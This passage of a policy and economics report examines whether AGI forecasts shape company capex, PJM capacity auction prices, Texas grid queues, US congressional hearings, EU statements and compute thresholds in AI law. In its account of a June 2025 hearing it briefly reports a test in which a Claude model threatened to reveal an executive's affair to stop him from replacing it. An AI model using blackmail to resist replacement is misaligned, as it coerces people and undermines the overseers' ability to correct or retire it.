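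Suppose AI then makes the equipment m times as productive. In the model, the companies want m times as much of it. In the first year they replace what has worn out and buy the extra equipment, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending from 2024 to 2027, divided by the original stock, is therefore

0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m = 1.75m − 0.75

Wachter and Wachter put total spending at $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock. This implies that the companies are spending as if AI had made their equipment nearly three times as productive (m ≈ 2.7).

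This result depends heavily on Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of spending in 2027, $1,090 billion, rather than on company plans. If spending in 2027 only matched their figure of $755 billion for 2026, m would be about 2.4. They also point out that the companies may be mistaken about AI, just as telecoms companies were mistaken when they laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s. Or each company may be building for a market it expects to win, although they cannot all win it.

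To estimate growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two later years. By 2030 AI then adds 5% to GDP if neither jump happens, 20% if one does and 58% if both do. Only the 5% figure follows from the investment data without this assumption. They choose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and cite AGI forecasts to show how uncertain people are. One is a Metaculus median of about 2028 for the first general AI system, which they consulted in March 2026, but a copy of the page from 15 March gives September 2032. They may have taken the date from Metaculus's question about weakly general AI. The discrepancy does not change their calculation, but the 20% and 58% figures are not independent support for AGI forecasts.

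The method also cannot show where companies got their beliefs. A finance chief who read *AI 2027* could order the same number of chips as one who looked only at a long list of waiting customers.

### Why a regression would not help

Regressing capex on forecast dates cannot settle the question, because the table has only five dates for weakly general AI, which means four revisions. With four observations, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher would also want to control for revenue, interest rates and new models. A regression with those three controls, the forecast and a constant has five coefficients, which four data points cannot determine, so very different explanations would fit the data perfectly.

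Splitting the spending by company would add little independent evidence, because all four companies follow the same AI news. The January, July and October plans also add little, because they are versions of the same year's budget. More than 1,600 people contribute to the Metaculus forecast, but their predictions are combined into one median at a time.

At one revision a quarter, it would take 14 years to collect as many quarters of data as the 56 that Gennaioli and colleagues had. Researchers could learn more quickly by asking the finance chiefs of many companies that buy computing power, every quarter, when they expect AGI. Their answers would differ within the same quarter, even though all of them had seen the same public news. Researchers could then check whether those who moved their dates earlier also raised their budgets, though a finance chief might still do both after seeing how well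 AI worked in their own company.

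## Electricity demand forecasts that set prices by rule

PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses its demand forecasts in a formula that helps set the price of generating capacity, so nobody has to infer their influence from the timing of events. PJM serves 67 million people in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. It forecasts their peak electricity demand in a future year, then holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM's 2025 forecast had peak demand rising by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centres.

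### From forecast to electricity bill

The auction pays power plants to be available when the grid needs them, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) covers the latest one, which PJM held in July 2026 for the year from June 2028. The process has five steps:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand. Its published figures imply a forecast of about 165,954 megawatts (MW).
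2. It adds a 20% reserve and converts the total into "unforced capacity", which counts each plant only for the output PJM expects from it when a shortage is most likely. Together these adjustments multiply the forecast by 0.9401, which gives a requirement of 156,013 MW.
3. PJM draws a demand curve around this requirement. The curve sets the price PJM will pay for each quantity, and the price falls as the quantity rises. A higher forecast shifts the curve, so PJM pays more for the same quantity unless the price is already at its upper limit.
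4. Plant owners state the lowest price they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first until supply meets the demand curve, and pays all successful sellers the same price.
5. Companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on.

In July 2026 the price reached its upper limit of $325 per MW per day. PJM bought 138,318 MW, so the total for the year was

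138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion

Customers will not pay exactly this amount, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices. But New Jersey's utility regulator said capacity prices were the main reason household bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02 a month in 2025, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*

Even at the maximum price, PJM was 6,831 MW short of its requirement, so a slightly lower forecast would have left the price at $325. The forecast would have had to be about 7,300 MW lower just to eliminate the shortfall.

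### The auctions without data centres

PJM's capacity price jumped from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. PJM also changed how it calculates the capacity power plants can offer that year, which reduced the amount they could offer, so the jump alone doesn't show how much data centres contributed.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates their contribution by rerunning the auctions. Each rerun keeps the sellers' offers, changes one input and recalculates the result. *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, changed the maximum and minimum prices. The next report in the series, which the American Public Power Association summarises, examined data-centre demand. The table shows the results of the data-centre reruns.

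| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Total cost, $ billion | Due to all data centres | Due to forecast data centres alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 | |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 | |
| All four | | 63.6 | 29.4 | |

The figures for 2025/26 come from the trade publication RTO Insider. The figures for the next two years come from the monitor's annual report (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) and from Utility Dive, another trade publication. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, gave Utility Dive the figure for the latest auction.

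Data centres that PJM expected but that were not yet running accounted for $21.3 billion over the first three auctions, out of $23.1 billion for all data centres. That leaves only $1.8 billion for existing ones, but the split depends on which group the analyst removes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capacity costs $50 if PJM needs up to 133 GW, and $80 more for each additional gigawatt. PJM needs 136 GW, including 3 GW for existing data centres and 3 GW for forecast ones, so the price is $290. Removing either group lowers the price to $50, and removing the other as well changes nothing. The analyst therefore attributes the whole increase to whichever group is removed first.

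Removing the forecast data centres first makes sense for measuring the forecast's influence, because existing ones need electricity whatever PJM predicts. But the $1.8 billion doesn't show that existing data centres have little effect.

Data centres caused only part of the increase, as Monitoring Analytics (2026) told PJM's members. Without any data centres, the latest auction would still have cost $10.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024/25.

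### The price cap

The forecast would have raised the auction's total cost far more without the price cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. When PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the cap and the accompanying price floor, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rose to $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result.

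The floor of $175 also limits how much a lower forecast can save. At that price, the capacity PJM bought in July would have cost about $8.8 billion, so the forecast could change the total for that quantity by at most $7.6 billion. The first auction in the table had neither the cap nor the floor, which may partly explain why data centres accounted for 63% of its cost but only 38% of the latest auction's.

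### What the reruns hold constant

The reruns provide a counterfactual, which studies of share prices and company budgets lack. The forecast clearly changed what PJM paid, so this case reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence.

Each estimate still depends on the assumption that sellers would have made the same offers. PJM makes the same assumption in its simulation and says it doesn't know how offers would have changed without the cap. The assumption is fairly safe for a single auction. PJM found that sellers had too much market power in July, so for existing plants it used the lower of the owner's offer and an approved maximum. Owners who expected high demand therefore had limited room to raise their offers.

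The assumption is weaker over several years. If PJM had forecast low demand since 2024, prices would have been lower and owners might have closed more plants. Later auctions would then have had less supply, and the saving would have been smaller than in the reruns.

The monitor also takes a side in the dispute. Monitoring Analytics (2026) proposed that the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30 include only ordinary demand and data centres that existed on 1 June 2026. In Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), Bowring called the results of three capacity auctions "not competitive", mainly because they included forecast data-centre demand. But when the monitor published its first reruns, which tested other rules, the other side, PJM (2024), replied that it did not take exception to the simulation results.

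The reruns also cannot show that customers wasted the money, because PJM will need the capacity if the data centres open on time. If only half of them open, the unnecessary cost could be much more or much less than half of the monitor's figure, because the price does not rise in proportion to demand.

That uncertainty led to a dispute over the next auction, which PJM scheduled for 9 to 15 December 2026. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to wait until it had cut data centres from the forecast. Consumer advocates from five states then took the matter to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM. According to Boursorama's *Les associations de défense des consommateurs demandent aux États-Unis*, they called the forecast outdated and speculative, and said it did not account for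 recent reports that data centres would need much less electricity than expected.

PJM answered that the price cap would keep costs from rising significantly. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the monitor expected the forecast to add $5 billion to $10 billion. Both could be right, because PJM was comparing the December auction with the previous one, which had also reached the cap, while the monitor seems to have been comparing it with an auction without data centres.

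### From applications to forecasts

PJM estimates ordinary demand with a model, then adds the demand that local utilities report from large new customers. The utilities get their figures from developers who have applied for a connection. A developer that doesn't know which site will get power first has good reason to apply for several. If it wants one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities, it adds 1,500 MW to the total, and the utilities may not know they are counting the same project.

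PJM's November 2026 filing lists "speculative requests" among the problems it wants to solve. Utility Dive reported that PJM's staff had earlier suggested that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy. PJM has also received an independent forecast from the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) that combines information about individual projects with an analysis of the whole market. The market analysis is a useful check because projects that look plausible individually may add up to more data centres than the industry could build or use.

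POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), about 90% of it for data centres. That is more than five times the grid's record peak of 91 GW, set on 22 July 2026.

Nobody plans for the whole 474 GW, but a forecaster has to guess how much of it will be built. Texas needs 47 GW for these customers if a tenth is built, about half of its record peak, and 95 GW if a fifth is, which is more than the record peak. A modest disagreement about how many applications are serious therefore changes the forecast by the output of dozens of large power plants.

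Texas had already tried to filter out weak applications. A June 2025 law requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, make financial commitments and show that they control a site. In February 2026, the state's utility commission set minimum standards for the information a utility must submit before ERCOT includes a proposed large customer in its forecast.

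On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue to connect to the grid and halted new approvals until it was finished. He said that data-centre growth could endanger the grid, and complained that companies had ignored a state survey of their water and power use. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered it (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint review of large requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

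The applications may have been partly self-defeating, because their number helped prompt a pause that delays the data centres they were for. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule under which a developer who withdraws would recover only 20% of its remaining deposit. This penalty would discourage speculative applications, but it would also give developers already in the queue a reason to stay.

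### Forecasts of buildings and forecasts of AI

PJM's auctions show that a forecast can move billions of dollars, but that forecast is of data-centre construction. The Texas queue includes data centres for cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud storage as well as AI, and each megawatt counts the same whatever its use.

An AGI forecast could affect the price indirectly. A developer who expects AGI by 2030 might apply for more power, or a consultant might assume faster growth in the market for computing. The reruns measure only how PJM's demand forecast affects the price, so they don't show how much those expectations contributed to the forecast. If every forecaster moved their AGI date from 2030 to 2040, the formula would give the same price until someone withdrew an application or PJM revised its forecast.

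### Few new power plants

If high prices led companies to build power plants, the forecast would be partly self-fulfilling, because it would help create the supply needed by the data centres it predicts. There is little sign of this so far. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought only 525 MW from new or expanded plants, down from 774 MW in the previous auction and less than a tenth of the shortfall.

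The total capacity on offer rose by 3,447 MW, but mostly because PJM credited plants with more reliable output and owners held back less of their existing capacity. Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less, mainly because of planned closures, so high prices evidently did not keep all old plants open either. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) cites Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who concludes that the current system does not bring new capacity online.

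One likely reason is that the July auction took place only about 23 months before the start of the year it covered, while PJM normally holds its auctions more than three years ahead. PJM also blames supply-chain problems and warns that the price cap can reduce investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because they don't know how much data-centre demand will materialise or how PJM will change its rules. The forecast can therefore raise the price by formula even though investors in new plants don't trust it.

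PJM now wants to buy about 6.8 GW of new supply separately, with contracts of up to fifteen years. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*), largely because of disagreement over who should pay. Under a revised plan, PJM would divide the cost according to growth in large customers' demand between the actual peak of summer 2026 and the forecast for 2028/29 (Phillips, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*). Long contracts should make new plants easier to finance, but they also shift the risk of a wrong forecast from the plants' owners to whoever pays for the contracts.

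## Forecasts in hearings, national strategies and regulations

Unlike PJM's demand forecast, which changes the price of capacity by formula, a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no set effect on law. A legislator who hears a forecast may act on it, quote it or forget it, and the public record often looks much the same in each case.

In 1979 Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, described several meanings of "using" research, which later scholars usually group into three. Use is instrumental if the research shapes a particular decision, for example when a committee sets a deadline because of a forecast date. It is conceptual if the research changes how people understand a problem, even if they decide nothing at the time. It is symbolic if people cite the research to support a position they already hold.

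Instrumental use belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, and symbolic use only on the second. Conceptual use is harder to place, because a legislator who started to take AGI seriously in 2025 might vote differently in 2027 without remembering which forecast made the difference. As a rough test, if a speaker could make the same proposal with AGI expected in 2040 instead of 2027, the date probably didn't matter much.

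### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes.

Leach found that industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing.

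Senators often repeated the predictions without the caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", as though AI could already do it. If he got the idea from Altman, this was conceptual use.

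Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said that a pause in development was not going to happen. Leach attributes this to a belief that AI is inevitable, but Blumenthal's stated reason was that companies were in a "gold rush" with few rules. That would make a pause just as hard to achieve if superhuman AI were twenty years away, so his conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the date.

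Leach's examples don't show that senators learned these beliefs from the witnesses. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed it from Dally's testimony. Leach also gives representative quotations instead of counts, and writes as a critic of what she calls AI hype, so another researcher might have chosen different passages.

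### Three witnesses with different timelines

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP discussed how the United States could stay ahead of China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). This hearing is the most useful one for this question because its three witnesses disagreed about how far anyone could predict AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it might be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come before anyone was prepared. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said it was difficult or impossible to predict how the competition over AI would develop.

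All three supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Mahnken called the controls extremely important, though he thought they would not be sufficient. He didn't rely on any date for AGI, so the case for export controls doesn't require expecting AGI soon.

The witnesses differed more over safety. Clark and Beall wanted the government to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Beall suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Mahnken worried more that the United States would move too slowly because it was thinking about everything that could go wrong. We would expect this pattern if believing that advanced AI would arrive soon made people favour testing, but three witnesses with different jobs and employers are weak evidence of that.

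The clearest attempt to use a forecast directly in a policy decision came when Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark how soon standard safety tests should exist. Clark said ideally within a year, because he expected powerful AI at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. But he also told Khanna that it was too early to decide whether testing should be mandatory, and the committee did not adopt his deadline at the hearing.

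Clark also forecast that the AI industry would need 50 GW of electricity by 2027. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, had just defended tax credits for clean energy, so the figure supported a position he already held. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked how to get more power on to the grid, and Clark proposed working backwards from 50 GW. Planners could use this forecast to decide how much to build. Anthropic would also benefit from cheaper and more plentiful power.

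Several members seemed more alarmed by experiments than by predicted dates, and nobody named METR, Epoch AI or *AI 2027*. Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Neal Dunn both asked about tests in which Anthropic's Claude models behaved dangerously. In one, a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing it.

Observers thought the hearing marked a change in attitudes. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' level of understanding would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* was less impressed, because most of the talk was about beating China, but it praised some of the questions about AGI. If these observers are right, something had changed how members thought, and the blackmail experiment is at least as plausible an explanation as Clark's forecast date.

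### The bills and the votes

Members discussed several bills at the hearing, and most of them already existed:

| Bill | What it would do | When its sponsors wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services | In the previous Congress |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to verify their location | Before the hearing |
| AI PLAN Act | Require a federal strategy for using AI | Before the hearing |
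| No Adversarial AI Act | Ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models | Introduced on the day |
| AGI Safety Act | Require AGI to share human values and obey laws that apply to people | Still in preparation |

The testimony cannot explain bills that members wrote before hearing it. Only the AGI Safety Act was explicitly about AGI. Krishnamoorthi presumably wouldn't have proposed it if he had thought AGI impossible, but the bill would make as much sense if AGI arrived in 2040 as in 2027.

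Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that week. Clark argued that, because the timeline was so short, states should keep the option to act if there was no federal framework. The Senate removed the moratorium within a week, by 99 votes to 1. Clark's forecast is unlikely to have caused this result, although his argument supported it. Transformer reports that several Republican senators and the governor of Arkansas already opposed the moratorium, and the 99 senators probably did not all expect powerful AI by early 2027.

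The annual defence law for 2026 offers some evidence that forecasts of powerful AI arriving soon did not strongly influence Congress. The law required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI companies it buys from, a subject the witnesses had also raised. But it set no deadline, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026. If Congress had expected powerful AI within a year or so, it would have had good reason to set one.

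### The vice president and *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance gave *AI 2027* its best-known political mention. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, published on 21 May 2025, he said he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, who had recently been Douthat's guest. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

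*AI 2027* describes such a race and how it could end in disaster, so Vance's answer is compatible with conceptual use. But he had already argued against excessive regulation of AI in a Paris speech in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared. He may have found support in it for a view of competition with China that he already held, or read it without changing his mind. His remark shows that the forecast reached the White House, the first rung of the ladder, and that he was willing to mention it, the second.

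### How forecasts change as people repeat them

In September 2025 a House subcommittee held another hearing, with a witness who did cite trend data. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), records that Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, cited METR's time horizon, which he said was doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would give

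2 h 17 min × 2 × 2 ≈ 9 hours

so Hammond expected agents to manage a full eight-hour working day within 8 to 14 months. He used this to argue that the government should monitor the most advanced AI systems in real time. He also wanted stronger export controls, more research on controlling AI, and new kinds of government institutions.

Hammond also repeated Clark's June forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 to the subcommittee. A researcher counting citations would count that forecast twice, once for each hearing.

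Legislators can also make mistakes when they repeat forecasts. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity" could come as early as 2026, and asked Hammond for his view. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" and leaned towards 2029, a date the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. Soon afterwards, Representative John McGuire told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026." A simple count of citations would include this as a legislator citing an expert's forecast, even though Hammond had just rejected that date.

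McGuire then asked whether producing more American energy would improve the country's chances in the AI race. Hammond thought it might be the most important factor. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association expected the singularity to take longer, but they also wanted a better electricity grid. Turner Lee also warned about environmental harm. Their agreement suggests that legislators could find support for new power supplies among people with quite different AI timelines.

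Mahmood's April 2026 testimony relies much more on measurements. He is the director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. His footnotes cite Epoch AI at least five times, and his most important figure is Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

He argues that the gap is too steady to come from independent innovation and probably reflects copying. Chinese companies allegedly question American models millions of times and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. But he reports that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. A persistent chip shortage could also keep them several months behind, so the steady gap alone is weak evidence of copying. His other evidence includes Anthropic's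 report that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Mahmood also uses past forecasts to argue that the government needs expert offices that can anticipate problems. He says that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* correctly identified security and China as central problems, and that a 2022 paper on computing trends predicted the growth in AI's demand for energy. The paper measured the computation used to train models, so the prediction about energy is an inference from it. One such expert office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce. It has 20 to 30 staff and has received $30 million since 2023. Mahmood suggests giving it $50–100 million a year.

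Mahmood chose forecasts that turned out well, and his case would be weaker if he had included failures. A different date for AGI would not change his proposal, because his argument is about forecasters' past success.

| Witness | Forecast or trend | Proposal | Would a different number change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Standard safety tests within a year | Yes, the deadline |
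| Clark, June 2025 | AI needs 50 GW by 2027 | More power supply | Yes, the amount |
| Hammond, September 2025 | Task length doubles every four to seven months | Real-time monitoring of AI | Perhaps its urgency |
| Mahmood, April 2026 | Chinese models are seven months behind | Action against copying, more money for CAISI | Probably not |

This written statement shows that trend data can support a policy without any prediction about AGI, though one statement can't represent all the hearings of 2026.

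A complete count of references to METR, Epoch AI and *AI 2027* in the world's legislatures would help researchers see which forecasts circulate and when. But it would miss indirect references, such as Beall's "San Francisco consensus", and would not distinguish symbolic from instrumental use.

### The European Commission's date

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," the Commission president said. She concluded that the next budget would have to respond fast to innovation.

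Her argument relied on how much the expected date had moved. If it had moved from 2050 to 2035 instead of to 2026, she could still have called for a flexible budget. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also gave the EU reasons to want one. Her use of the forecast was therefore probably symbolic, or at most conceptual.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission what the statement was based on. About three months later, the Commission answered that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and Turing Award winner.

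RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 AI scientists then asked her to retract the claim and seek impartial evidence. A week later, more than 200 had signed. Their letter calls the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*).

The signatories are right that all three executives benefit when people expect rapid progress, but this passage of the letter mentions only the executives. If L'Indipendente's account is accurate, the Commission also relied on Bengio, an academic.

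The date most resembles Amodei's October 2024 forecast, but von der Leyen left out his caveat that powerful AI might take much longer than 2026, just as the American senators had left out Altman's caveats. We don't know which of Amodei's statements the Commission used, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation has also entered policy. They point out that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. The Commission published the plan in April 2025, so the speech in May cannot have influenced it, though both may reflect the same belief inside the Commission. If officials decided to build larger public computing centres because of that belief, they used the forecast instrumentally. The sentence in the plan does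 not show whether they would have built smaller ones without the forecast.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, links the EU's recent shift from regulation towards innovation to European fears that strict rules could leave Europe behind in the AI race or drive companies abroad. Those fears could justify the same computing centres even if AI progressed slowly.

### National strategies

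National AI strategies often combine a prediction with a plan to help it come true. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that the strategies present AI as inevitable and highly disruptive, and argued that governments help create this future by announcing it and committing resources to it. Critics make a similar claim about AGI forecasts. But a government can promise money for AI because it wants jobs or military strength, and add the prediction afterwards.

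A strategy is better evidence of instrumental use when it contains a calculation. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended increasing public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. It argued that this would not cost twenty times as much, because hardware keeps improving. For example, if a pound bought four times as much computing by 2030, a twentyfold increase in capacity would need five times the spending. If hardware improved more slowly, the government would have to spend more or accept a smaller increase. However, the calculation depends on the trend in computing prices, not on whether or when AGI is expected.

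### Numbers in the law

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a safety law from September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

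The European threshold was based on models that already existed. In December 2023 the Commission explained that 10²⁵ operations would capture the most advanced ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold was five times that estimate and above any publicly known model of the time, so it was aimed at the next generation.

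A forecast of growth in computation tells legislators when a model will cross the threshold. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of k each year, the time they need to grow fivefold is

t = ln 5 / ln k

If training compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, a model would cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations about 1.2 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, in mid-2024. If compute doubles each year, a model would cross it after 2.3 years, in mid-2025. Legislators who wanted to regulate only the next generation of models could choose 10²⁶ under either forecast.

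The computation thresholds in AI legislation depend largely on a general belief that models become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, as developers use more computation. A limit on computation would have made little sense if the evidence had shown no such relationship. This is probably the best example of instrumental use in AI legislation, but legislators used research on scaling and estimates for existing models, and didn't need a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

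Governments can also copy a number from an existing rule for convenience. California adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations two years after Biden's order, when the largest models had probably already passed it. A company that had complied with the federal rule would have known how to count its operations, which is a practical reason to keep the number, unrelated to forecasts. The rules are also unlikely to make forecasts of fast progress self-fulfilling, because they impose duties on developers and don't provide money or chips.

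### Rivalry with China

Security rivalry is the main alternative explanation for the American policies. It can explain export controls, faster construction of power plants and bans on Chinese models without any forecast of AGI. AI is already useful for surveillance, cyberattacks and military planning, so a government might want to keep it from a rival even if AI never reached human level.

In the case of export controls, the order of events supports this explanation. The United States imposed its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and well before Clark's testimony or *AI 2027*. Those forecasts could have influenced later efforts to tighten the controls but not the original decision, though earlier predictions about AI may have influenced that decision.

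Comparisons with China can also be persuasive without an AI forecast. Torres told the June 2025 hearing that China had built more than 400 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had built a little over 50 GW. Someone who wanted to keep up with China would find that worrying whatever they believed about AGI.

Rivalry does not explain every proposal from members and witnesses. Beall wanted to test whether people could lose control of AI, and to discuss limits on superintelligence with China. Representative Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement similar to the Geneva Conventions. Someone who cared only about winning would have little reason to propose these measures, which make more sense if AI might soon become dangerous to everyone.

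A hypothetical example shows why such proposals are better evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that short timelines influenced a particular legislator. Most legislators who worry about China support export controls anyway, so suppose that 95% of influenced legislators and 90% of the others support them. Learning that this legislator supports the controls then raises the probability of influence only from 30% to 31%. If 30% of influenced legislators and 5% of the others want tests for loss of control, learning that this legislator wants them instead raises the probability from 30% to 72%. We still would not know whether a published forecast, a conversation with an AI company or the blackmail experiment had convinced them.

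Forecasts that superintelligence is near can also make rivalry between countries more urgent, and that rivalry makes it harder to respond to the forecasts by slowing down. Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. If he is right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, whereas a country that fell behind in an ordinary technology could catch up.

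Governments that take AI forecasts seriously and worry about China still have a choice of policies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme similar to the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Mahmood quotes this recommendation, shares the commission's concern about China and takes forecasts seriously. But he thinks private competition has served the United States well, and he fears that China might be the country to put its AI industry under state control.

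## Forecasts, incidents and the slowdown measures of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies paused some training, withheld models and called for slower progress. This period is the best test so far of whether forecasts of dangerous AI can be self-defeating. But AI systems also caused several security incidents during it, and the companies may have been responding to those rather than to forecasts.

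### The warnings before July

Similar warnings had appeared for years without much effect. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence in 2025. No leading company seems to have stopped training in response to either.

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, with trend data on how much AI was speeding up AI development. The company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster, and Tom's Hardware reports that the best result rose from roughly three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Despite these measurements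 and its expectation of self-improving AI, Anthropic said it would slow down only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same.

The American government had also forced some delays by late July. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The officials were reacting to news about what existing models could do.

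### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the White House accord

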